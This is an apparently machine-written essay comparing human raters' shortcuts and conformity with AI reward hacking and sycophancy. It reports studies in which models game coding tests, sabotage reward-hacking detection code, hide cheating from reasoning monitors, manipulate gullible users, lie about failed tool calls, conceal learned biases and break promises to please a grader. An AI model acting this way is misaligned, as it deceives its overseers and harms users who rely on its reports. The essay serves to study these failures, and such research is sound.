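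In their second experiment, people searched for words hidden in puzzles. Some were paid for each word they found and others for each puzzle they completed, which was a quota. The quota produced better work for less pay. This result doesn't necessarily apply to vendors that pay raters for each finished comparison. Software can check that someone has found the words in a puzzle, but a comparison counts as finished as soon as the rater clicks, so the rater is paid whether or not they have done the work properly.

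Later studies of bonuses for good work have had mixed results. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues, 2015) found that bonuses improved quality on tasks such as proofreading, where extra effort reliably turns up more errors, but only if the bonus was large enough for workers to notice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) briefly reviews this research and reports that other experiments found no effect, and that higher fixed pay hasn't consistently improved labels either.

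Their own experiment is closer to modern rating work, where people increasingly check AI output. They paid 2,784 people £1.95 each to look at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure supposedly extracted by AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they knew every right answer.

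Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The extra step made people mark fewer figures as wrong, as one would expect if they favoured the answer that took less work. They missed more of the AI's mistakes, but they also wrongly "corrected" fewer accurate figures. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, and in the raw results it was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. On a task where most of the AI's figures were wrong, the same tendency could seriously reduce accuracy. Unlike random carelessness, it pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

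The researchers also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, that the bonus may have been too small, or that it may have seemed out of reach. The second explanation is plausible because the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning. The first is plausible too. Participants caught 82% of simple errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, which suggests that they often lacked knowledge a bonus couldn't give them.

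None of this directly tests the effect of a time limit. Participants who took longer over the task did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Slow participants may have been careful or confused. The review also mentions a 2022 experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, in which people relied more on an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to decide. That is the closest evidence here to a causal test of deadlines, but it concerns people advised by AI rather than people comparing two chatbot answers.

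Researchers have also tried to measure how many online workers use chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West (2023) asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33% and 46% of them had used a language model. The sample was small, and summarising is an especially easy task to hand to a chatbot. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a larger follow-up by the same group and others, estimated that about 30% of workers used one when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use chatbots, and making chatbots harder to use, cut that by about half. In a separate survey by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions.

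The three figures are close despite very different methods, but they all concern writing. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better submits only a click, so there is no text to examine. The rate among people producing preference labels could be much lower than a third because clicking is already quick, or higher because using a chatbot for this is so hard to detect.

### Models that pass the test without doing the task

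The best measurements of reward hacking come from coding, where software runs the model's program and scores the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published counts for several models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3, released that April, exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, for instance, o3 sometimes produced one that was scored as fast but wasn't. METR suspected that the rates differed so much partly because the model could see exactly how the research tasks were scored.

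Counts like these depend on someone deciding which solutions are cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) avoids that judgment by changing the tests in existing coding problems so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds two numbers, while a changed test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 and 2. A program that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass counts as a violation. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of these problems, built from real software projects.

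Fairly small changes to the set-up greatly reduced cheating. A stricter prompt that told GPT-5 to stop if the tests were faulty, rather than work around them, cut its cheating rate on a set of shorter problems from over 90% to about 1%. On another set, giving the model a way to stop and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. Such instructions don't always work, however. METR found that asking o3 to solve a task in the intended way made little difference on one of the tasks where it cheated most.

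These rates are for models from 2025, but the 2026 study of specification gaming discussed earlier shows that the problem continued after them.

No rater scored any of this work, so it supports the view that reward hacking by models resembles shortcuts by raters, and counts against inheritance from raters as a general explanation. But models such as o3 and GPT-5 had been through a great deal of other training before these tests, some of it on human data, so the tests can't rule out every human influence. People also write many of the tests and rubrics that software applies. A rushed worker may write a sloppy test that a model can exploit, in which case the worker's incentives would matter even though the grading is automatic. In *ImpossibleBench*, though, the faults in the tests were deliberate.

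### What a model learns from cheating

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues tested what a habit of reward hacking leads to. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to game coding tests, using extra training documents in some versions and the prompt in others. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own collection, choosing tasks they knew a model could cheat on.

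The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point, it also began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks, in ways nobody had trained it to. It became more willing to cooperate with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about hiding its real aims by appearing to behave well. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, including code from the researchers' own project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

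Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts then fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved on longer tasks it carried out by itself, so a rater who saw only its chat answers would not have noticed.

Surprisingly, the researchers got the best results by telling the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable and even useful. The model still cheated almost every time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting. It argues that because cheating normally goes with being untrustworthy, learning to cheat had also made the model more like an untrustworthy character, and that giving permission removed this association. The company compares this with party games such as Mafia, where lying to other players doesn't make someone a dishonest person.

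The experiment used tasks chosen because they were easy to cheat on and a model already given knowledge of how to cheat, so it doesn't measure how often normal training produces such a model. It does show that the spread can happen in real training tasks, without human labels rewarding the cheating.

A different experiment gives some support to the idea that models inherit gaming from raters. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate about a thousand examples of harmless gaming, such as a poem written to satisfy a crude scoring rule rather than to be good. GPT-4.1 then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. It also showed unrelated problems, such as trying to avoid being shut down. The researchers created the examples for the experiment and did not simulate time limits on raters. But a model that learns gaming by imitation could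 in principle learn it from demonstrations written by people who were gaming their own scores. It is unknown whether real vendor data contains enough such demonstrations to matter.

### How close the resemblance is

Time pressure affects raters far more than it affects models. A rater who cuts a task from 20 minutes to five gains 15 minutes. Models often work under limits on time or length, but they have no use for spare time, and finishing early doesn't increase their reward unless the developer builds speed into it. The spam at Scale AI resembles reward hacking more closely than rushed rating does, because it seems to have come from a gap between what passed the check and what the client wanted, and didn't need a tight deadline.

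Raters and models are most alike when honest work can't succeed. The Outlier worker who had two hours to provoke an AI model could do everything right and earn nothing, and GPT-5 was given tests that no correct program could pass. GPT-5 cheated far less once it had an acceptable way to stop. Raters who can skip a task without penalty have the same option, so Google's change of policy looks like a mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters by comparing label quality with and without a paid option to skip.

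Raters and models both vary in how aware they are of taking shortcuts. The retail expert who consulted chatbots knew what her client wanted. The participants who flagged fewer errors when flagging required typing may not have noticed that they were doing so. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its cheating fitted what the user had intended, it answered no every time. This shows that o3 could tell the difference when asked, but not that it was considering the difference while it worked. Some models write out a plan to cheat in their reasoning, and developers have used this to catch them.

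Checks can change behaviour in ways the checker didn't want. One document for reviewers on OpenAI projects, quoted by Cox, warns them not to tell raters what gave away their use of AI, because that would make it easier to hide. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI report a similar effect in a model. They had a second model read the first one's reasoning, which caught a lot of cheating. But when they penalised the first model in training for reasoning that looked like cheating, it eventually learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. Training changes a model directly, so unlike a rater, it doesn't have to find out what the checker is looking for.

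Raters and models differ most in whether taking shortcuts leads to other misconduct. Anthropic's model went from gaming tests to sabotaging safety research. There is no comparable evidence about raters, and no obvious reason to think that someone who skims tax answers to make rent becomes less trustworthy in the rest of their life. In the one case of sabotage that Cox reports, the rater gave bad ratings in order to damage the models, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the cheating came before the sabotage.

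## Golden answers, agreement scores and reviewers: conformity in raters and sycophancy in models

A tight deadline affects how carefully raters judge two answers, but scoring raters against someone else's choice can change what they are judging, even without a deadline.

Suppose a rater is 70% sure that answer A is better than answer B. The platform pays her $2.50 if the reviewer agrees with her choice and nothing if he doesn't. She knows from past work with this reviewer that he likes long answers. B is longer, so she thinks there is an 80% chance that he will choose it. Choosing A would earn her $0.50 on average and choosing B would earn $2.00, so she chooses B.

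Her 70% confidence in A doesn't affect that calculation. If she were 99% sure of A, B would still pay four times as much, as long as her forecast of the reviewer stayed the same. The preference label records B as better, although the person who read both answers most carefully thinks it probably isn't. The developer then trains the reward model on her forecast of the reviewer's opinion, treating it as her own opinion.

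Her own view can still help her predict what the reviewer will think. If she knew only that he picks the better answer nine times out of ten, she would expect him to choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%, and she would expect to earn more by answering honestly. That can change when she knows something about him that has little to do with quality. She might still choose A because she wants to be honest, at an average cost of $1.50, which many people would accept once but fewer would accept forty times a day.

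### Matching a fixed answer

On a golden question, a rater is predicting the answer chosen by whoever wrote the key. This is usually harmless on factual questions, because a rater who knows that sound travels faster in water than in air can answer without knowing anything about the key's author. If the key is always right, a rater who is 70% sure of A expects to earn $1.75 for choosing A and $0.75 for choosing B.

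Questions of tone or helpfulness are harder. If the question writer marked the warmer of two accurate answers as better, a rater who prefers the plainer one loses points until she learns to pick the warmer one. Liu and colleagues recommend disguising golden questions as ordinary tasks, but raters then have to apply the question writer's taste to every task, so a few dozen golden questions could influence thousands of labels.

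One advantage of a fixed key is that the vendor can inspect it. If the best raters keep failing the same question, someone can recheck the question.

### Matching other raters

Many comparisons have no answer key, so vendors score raters against each other. Economists call the simplest version output agreement. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) describes it as paying a participant only if their answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer. When most of the crowd holds the correct answer, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by changing strategy alone.

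*Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that under this rule, a rater's expected payment for an answer is proportional to the chance that her peer gives the same answer, given what she has seen. Honesty therefore earns her the most if her own judgment is also her best guess about everyone else's. This is not the case for raters who know they are in a minority. For example, a nurse rating medical answers alongside generalists may be certain that a dose is wrong and that most of the others won't notice. The paper also proves that no payment rule of this general kind makes honesty strictly the best policy regardless of what raters believe about one another.

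Raters can also agree without judging anything. If honest raters agree on 75% of comparisons, they earn 75% of the maximum. If they all pick the longer answer every time, they earn the maximum without reading the answers. This is also an equilibrium, because a rater who starts reading and disagreeing with the others loses money.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that raters who start out honest will stay honest. Earlier theory mostly assumed that a rater's impression is as simple as the report, so that someone asked whether an essay is good sees either a good essay or a bad one. Real impressions come in degrees, so the rater has to decide how good an essay must be to be reported as good.

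In their example, each rater's impression is a number made up of the essay's real quality plus a personal error. Both parts average zero and vary equally, so half of any unusually high impression is probably error. The designer tells raters to answer "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A rater with an impression of 0.11 should answer "high", but her best guess about a colleague's impression is only 0.055, below the threshold. She puts the chance that the colleague answers "high" at about 48%, so she expects to earn more by answering "low".

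The same goes for everyone with an impression between 0.1 and 0.2. Once the people nearest the line switch to "low", the line effectively moves up, say to 0.13, which gives the next group a reason to switch. Eventually everybody answers "low" regardless of the essay. If everyone who stood to gain switched at once, the line's value would double at every step. A line at exactly zero would hold only until a small error moved it either way.

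The example assumes that raters work out these odds or learn them by trial and error, and that they apply a single cutoff to their impressions. But a rater comparing two chatbot answers could use any cue that other raters are likely to use. Frongillo and colleagues mention, but set aside, the known problem of raters who base their reports on something like the first word of an essay.

### What players do when agreement pays

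People do find these equilibria, at least in a game. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers play children collecting sweets on Halloween. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house that gave out both, and then told a clown which they had. The clown couldn't check the claim, and paid each player according to how it compared with another player's.

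In one version, two claims of M&M's earned $1.50, two claims of gummy bears earned $1.20, and a mismatch earned 30 cents or less. If everyone had played honestly, earnings would have averaged 91 cents. Groups of three played 20 rounds and couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. The share of groups in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. About 5% of groups ended with everyone telling the truth.

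The researchers then made both kinds of match pay $1.50, hoping that players wouldn't know which to settle on. In 36% of groups, players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Another version made blanket agreement pay very badly. That stopped players from agreeing blindly, but no group ended up honest.

A final group of players got a flat 90 cents a round whatever they claimed, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that paying for agreement can do harm when telling the truth is about as easy as playing strategically. Telling the truth was very easy in this game, since players only had to report which sweet they had. But judging two answers about tax law takes work, and flat pay gives a rater no reason to do it. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, which no vendor would tell its raters. The experiment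 is good evidence that people can converge on an uninformative answer without talking to each other, but weaker evidence that paid raters do so.

Raters usually can't see each other's choices, but they do see their own agreement scores. A rater whose score falls whenever she picks the shorter answer can infer that her colleagues tend to prefer longer ones. Output agreement belongs to a family of payment rules called peer prediction, and more elaborate rules in that family try to remove the reward for blind agreement.

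In September 2025 the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's interviews with people who rated Google's AI products through GlobalLogic. When two raters' scores didn't match, they held a consensus meeting to work out why. One rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answer. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the paper that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway the group.

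Such a meeting can improve a label, because one rater may have caught a factual error that the other missed. It can also produce a label that reflects only who argued harder. Either way, the two raters now agree, and a vendor would be wrong to count their agreement as independent confirmation.

### High agreement for the wrong reasons

Laboratories care about agreement partly because they have few other quick signs of quality. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, stresses that it shows whether raters are consistent, but consistent raters can all be measuring the wrong thing. Agreement can be high because the guidelines are biased or oversimplified, and it can be low because a question has no single answer.

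The usual statistics correct for luck. Cohen's kappa, one of the most common, compares the share of items on which two raters agree, P_o, with the share on which they would agree by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e)

Suppose two inattentive raters each click the left-hand answer 90% of the time, at random. Chance alone would make them agree on 82% of comparisons, so their kappa is zero even though the raw agreement rate looks respectable.

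Suppose two raters always pick the longer answer, which appears on the left half the time. They agree on every comparison, while chance would produce 50% agreement, so their kappa is a perfect 1. Two raters who read every answer carefully but disagree on a fifth of the comparisons get 0.6. Kappa can't detect a shared shortcut such as choosing by length, although it does correct for raters favouring the same button.

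Tight deadlines could lead more raters to take the same shortcuts. James warns that they encourage superficial judgments, "potentially inflating agreement for the wrong reasons". The review cites work from 2022 for this possibility but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. The mechanism is plausible because every rater can see length, confidence and neat formatting within seconds, but only those who check will find a subtle factual error. A vendor that shortened its time limit might then see agreement rise and conclude that its raters were coping well.

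Careful selection of raters doesn't remove the problem. James notes that a group of experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely but amplify their shared biases. A mixed crowd's ratings are noisier, but on contested matters such as offensiveness, some of that noise may be real differences of opinion that the developer would want to know about.

### Matching someone who can end the job

A reviewer has power over the rater, which an answer key or an anonymous peer does not. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task, called the requester, can reject the finished work, which leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rate. Other requesters use that rate to decide who may take their tasks. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed US workers on the site and kept 148 usable responses. Unexplained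 rejections frustrated workers, and 36% said that a requester's record of approving work influenced whether they started a task.

Huang and colleagues suggest admitting workers with an approval rate of at least 98%, which matches the median figure that workers themselves considered reasonable. But this threshold leaves raters little room to disagree with reviewers. Suppose a rater honestly disagrees with the reviewers on 5% of tasks, and the reviewers reject every answer they disagree with. To stay at 98%, she has to give in on three of every five disagreements, even if she is right every time.

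She also has to work out what the reviewer checks, which may not be quality. Some requesters set a minimum response time to catch people who rush. In the survey, 41.5% of workers said they do other things until the time is up.

When a question about sentiment or a subjective rating confused the surveyed workers, 69% wanted to know its purpose, a larger share than wanted more context. Knowing what the labels are for can help a worker judge better, but it can also help her guess what the requester wants to hear. The survey results don't show which of these reasons workers had, and a conscientious worker may have both.

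If someone also checks the reviewer, the reviewer has the same reason as the rater to predict his checker's judgment. The rater is then predicting the reviewer's prediction, and it may be that nobody records which answer they think is better.

### When matching is the job

Employers do have good reasons to ask for conformity. An exam board wants two markers to give the same essay about the same mark, and a marker who ignores the mark scheme because she trusts her own taste is doing the job badly. Rating guidelines serve the same purpose, since a developer that wants a chatbot to behave consistently can't have each rater rewarding a different idea of a good answer.

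The rater in the first example may be in the marker's position. If the client wants thorough answers and the guidelines include this, she should apply the reviewer's preference for length, and B is the correct label. Her 70% was based on her own idea of "better", which she wasn't hired to apply. The reviewer may also have seen client complaints that never reached her, in which case deferring to him is a sensible use of evidence. James reports that structured feedback and worked examples make novice raters more consistent, and much of that gain is presumably ordinary learning.

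This defence works best for matters the client is entitled to decide, such as length or tone, because guidelines can't change facts such as the speed of sound in air. It also depends on the reviewer applying the guidelines rather than his own habits, and the rater often can't tell which the reviewer is doing.

The defence also does not cover paying raters for matching each other. In Frongillo and colleagues' example, the designer announced a clear standard and the raters understood it, but paying them for agreement drew them away from it. A vendor that pays raters to agree with each other may therefore make them less likely to follow a common standard.

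### Models that adapt to the user

Models trained on approval can also learn to give different judges different answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on feedback from simulated users. Another language model simulated the user and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards conversations rated especially highly and away from those rated poorly, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

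In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and some approved when it encouraged them. When all users approved of encouragement, a chatbot that at first gave almost entirely proper advice learned within a few rounds to encourage the harmful behavior.

The researchers then made only 2% of users easily swayed. Each conversation came with background on the user, which might suggest that the person was gullible or made their own decisions. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the background didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

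Simple arithmetic shows why training would favour adapting replies to each user. Suppose users approve of 90% of replies that suit them and 20% of those that don't. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average approval of 88.6%, encouraging everyone earns 21.4%, and adapting to each user earns 90%. The gain over sound advice is only 1.4 points, but the reward includes no penalty for adapting.

The change did not show up in average scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% gullible users did no worse than before training. A vendor that checks only a rater's overall agreement score would similarly miss a rater who changes her judgments to suit one reviewer in fifty.

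Another experiment added something like a reviewer. A chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error brought bad feedback, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. The researchers then used a separate AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot began discouraging users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The screening model was worse at recognising this as harmful. Filtering helped in some other settings.

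The users were simulated, and the models are now old and small. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. The exception is when raters write their own prompts and chat with the model, because their messages reveal something about them. The rater in the first example was adapting to a particular man whose habits she had studied. A chatbot can adapt to a user in a similar way during a conversation, but a chatbot trained on labels from paid raters it knows nothing about mostly can't.

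### Teaching a model what reward models like

In RLHF, the same reward model scores a policy's outputs again and again. In December 2025 Anthropic published *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, in which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt a model from an earlier Anthropic study so that outsiders could examine it. The model had learned in advance what the reward model favors.

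The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model, and trained it on invented documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense, and lower scores to health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. At this stage the model was only learning about the biases from text, much as a new rater might read forum posts about what reviewers like.

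For preference training, the researchers next had the model write several answers to each prompt, sometimes with instructions to exploit the biases. An AI classifier counted how many biases each answer exploited. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair, without a separate reward model. They kept five of the biases out of this stage by removing examples that involved them.

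Exploitation increased both for the biases in the preference training and for the five that the researchers had held back, which the model had read about but never been trained to act on. The model seems to have learned something closer to "do what reward models score highly" than a list of separate tricks. Similarly, a rater who got good scores for indulging 45 of a reviewer's tastes might start indulging five others that she had only heard about.

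Imitation didn't have this effect. When the researchers trained the model to copy the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more than before but the held-back ones less. They suggest that their filter probably missed some answers that could have exploited a held-back bias but didn't, and that copying these taught the model not to exploit that bias. DPO is less affected because it learns from the contrast between two answers.

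The researchers also tested whether the model's response depended on who held a preference. They showed it several news articles, one of which mentioned a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points, and then asked about a different article. The article attributed the preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as a mathematician or an academic reviewer. In a version built on Claude Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, the extra weight given to reward models' preferences grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama version, the increase was small and could easily have been chance. The spread to held-back biases is therefore well supported, but the idea that the model was specifically trying to please reward models rests mainly on the Haiku result.

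The researchers produced this behaviour deliberately by inventing biases and choosing training pairs that rewarded exploiting them. Their experiment shows that preference training can turn a model's knowledge of a judge into a general habit of catering to it, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

No paid rater supplied the approval in either set of experiments, so they support resemblance and are silent on inheritance.

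### Predicting a judge and caring what it thinks

The cleanest way to test whether someone is tailoring their answers to a judge is to change only what they believe about the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training, before any safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

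Each copy was then given a task that it could finish only by using a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use the tool. Late in o3's training, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. Earlier in training the figures were 40% and 24%.

This resembles the first example in this section, with the rater's opinion staying the same while what she expects the reviewer to prefer changes. A vendor could run the same test on people by telling half of its raters that the reviewer favours long answers and the other half that he favours short ones. If labels differed greatly between the groups, much of the data would reflect what raters thought the reviewer wanted.

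Sensitivity to a judge doesn't reveal a motive, however. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, that a model might value approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Their measure doesn't distinguish between these motives. The rater's motive is easier to guess, because she needs the money, but she would give the same label if she admired the reviewer or he had persuaded her.

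When Williams and colleagues let their chatbot write out its reasoning before replying to a gullible user, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. It was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, but it seldom wrote of harming them for any other reason. Written reasoning isn't always a fair guide, as the researchers acknowledge, but if it is here, the chatbot may not have been weighing up approval. It was then less like a rater who privately thinks A and clicks B than like one who has come to believe in B after enough corrections.

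Asking the model directly doesn't settle the matter either. When questioned, Sheshadri and colleagues' model at first attributed its odd habits to reward models' biases. In a final stage of training, the researchers taught it to conceal this. It then almost never mentioned the biases and gave innocent explanations instead, but the habits remained.

Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI describes a test in which o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the late stage of capabilities training and release, falsification fell from 95% to under 1%, and written reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 55% to 3%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had started behaving honestly for honest reasons or had just stopped writing about the grader.

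Pleasing a judge is also different from flattering a user, although the two coincide when the user is the judge, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments. In RLHF with paid raters, the policy is trained against a reward model, which is fitted to the raters' labels, and a conforming rater may choose those labels to match what she thinks a reviewer likes. If she expects him to favour answers that go along with the user's mistakes, her labels will teach sycophancy, but if she expects him to penalise those answers, her labels will teach the model to correct people. Whether real preference data favour sycophancy has to be checked in the data.

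## How rater behaviour enters the labels, the reward model and the policy

A preference label records which answer the rater chose, but not why. The developer trains on the label in the same way whether the rater checked every fact, skimmed both answers or guessed what a reviewer wanted. Rater behaviour can affect the model only through patterns in these choices, and training preserves some patterns much better than others.

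In the example of the parent who believes that sound travels faster in air than in water, answer A corrects the mistake, while answer B agrees with it in a warm, confident tone. Suppose careful raters choose the accurate answer in 70% of pairs like this one. In the other 30%, they either share the parent's belief or miss the error. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 in favour of accuracy.

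### Two models of a careless rater

Liu and colleagues, who worked out how raters respond to threshold bonuses, also give two simple models of what low effort does to labels. In one, the rater gives full attention to a share θ of the pairs and flips a coin on the rest. If careful raters choose the accurate answer with probability p, this rater chooses it with probability:

θp + (1 − θ)/2

With θ = ½, the accurate answer's win rate falls from 70% to 60%, and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. The win rate's lead over 50% shrinks in proportion to θ, here from 20 points to 10, but whichever answer careful raters favour stays ahead as long as θ is above zero.

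The other model describes a rater who looks at every pair, but less sharply. Here θ multiplies the reward gap inside the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

With θ = ½ the gap halves to 0.42, and the accurate answer again wins about 60% of the time. The two models differ more on easy pairs. If careful raters choose the better answer 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94. The less sharp rater chooses it 81% of the time, which reduces the gap to 1.47, while the coin-flipper chooses it 72.5% of the time, which reduces the gap to 0.97. With half the labels random, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.10. A reward model trained on such data will have difficulty distinguishing a disastrous answer from a mediocre one.

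If the software shuffles the positions of the answers, a rater who always clicks the left-hand one has the same effect as one who chooses at random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that errors that all favour one side are equivalent in training to errors in both directions, provided that each side is equally likely to hold the better answer. If the software always showed the newest model's answer on the left, always clicking left would favour that model.

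Experiments with artificial noise mostly support the two models. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped winners and losers at random in four public datasets. A coin flip gives the right label half the time, so swapping 30% of labels does as much damage as replacing 60% with coin flips. With that much noise, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy at picking the winner. At the lower figure, a reward model that had been 65% accurate would fall to 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But as the noise increased, the predictions drifted towards 50% rather than reversing. This happened across all the datasets and models, to different extents.

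The accuracy figures count only which answer scores higher, so they don't show how much the gaps between scores have shrunk. Buying more labels makes it more likely that the right answer scores higher, but it doesn't restore the gaps. With a true win rate of 60%, the wrong answer gets a majority about 17% of the time with ten labels and about 2% of the time with 100. The gap still approaches 0.41 as the company buys more labels.

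### Carelessness that points one way

If raters use a shared shortcut instead of coin flips, half the labels still come from careful judgment, but the other half come from picking whichever answer sounds more confident and agreeable. On these pairs that is usually B, so the shortcut picks the accurate answer only 20% of the time. Overall, raters then pick the accurate answer 45% of the time, and the reward gap is −0.20, which means the reward model scores the mistake above the correction.

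Coin flips produce label noise, meaning errors in no consistent direction. The shortcut produces systematic label bias, meaning errors that consistently favour the same kind of answer. Extra labels worsen the effect of this bias, because the accurate answer gets a majority by luck about a quarter of the time with ten labels but almost never with 1,000.

Raters must share the shortcut for it to have this effect. Suppose half of the shortcut labels came from raters who liked agreeable answers and picked the accurate answer 20% of the time, and half came from raters who liked blunt answers and picked it 80% of the time. Their choices would average 50%, and the effect on the reward model would be the same as with the coin flips.

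For *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) flipped some of the labels in Anthropic's public preference data, either at random or in a way that favoured shorter answers. They then trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the altered data, using several methods. One was Dr. DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) designed to handle noisy labels. When the researchers flipped 20% or more of the labels according to length, Dr. DPO ranked test pairs less accurately than ordinary DPO. This suggests that a method designed to handle random errors can reduce accuracy when the errors are systematic. The bias was artificial and the model was small, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

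Raters can create a bias without adopting a rule like "pick the friendlier one". Both of Liu and colleagues' models assume that raters apply effort equally to every pair and every aspect of an answer. Real noise is less even, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. Tone is also much quicker to judge than accuracy.

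Suppose the gap of 0.85 has two parts: 2.05 in favour of A for accuracy, minus 1.20 for B's warmer tone. If a rater gives everything half as much attention, both parts halve and A still leads. But if a rater notices tone as well as ever and checks facts half as well, the gap becomes 1.025 − 1.20, or about −0.18, which favours B. The shared shortcut gives nearly the same result, but this rater has only cut back on checking facts. Because that is the slowest part of the job, tight deadlines are more likely to produce bias than the coin-flip model suggests.

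The usual checks can miss this bias. One check is how often raters agree, but in the worked example, two careful raters who judge independently agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), whereas two who always follow the shortcut agree on 68% (0.2² + 0.8²). The developer can also test the reward model on labels held back from training, but if these come from the same raters, they contain the same bias. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that testing the finished policy with human approval has a similar weakness, because the people who judge the result can make the same mistakes as the people who supplied the training labels.

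### From the reward gap to the policy

RLHF maximises average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. If the developer could solve that problem exactly, the trained policy would give each answer a probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward/β)

For two answers, this means that training multiplies the starting odds by exp(reward gap/β). The factor 1/β is the reward weight, so β = 0.2 multiplies the reward gap by 5. Some papers use β for the weight itself, in which case β would be 5 here. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the three sets of labels lead to very different policies.

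| Source of the labels | Accurate answer wins | Reward gap | Accurate answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful raters | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| Half careful, half coin flips | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |
| Half careful, half shared shortcut | 45% | −0.20 | 27% |

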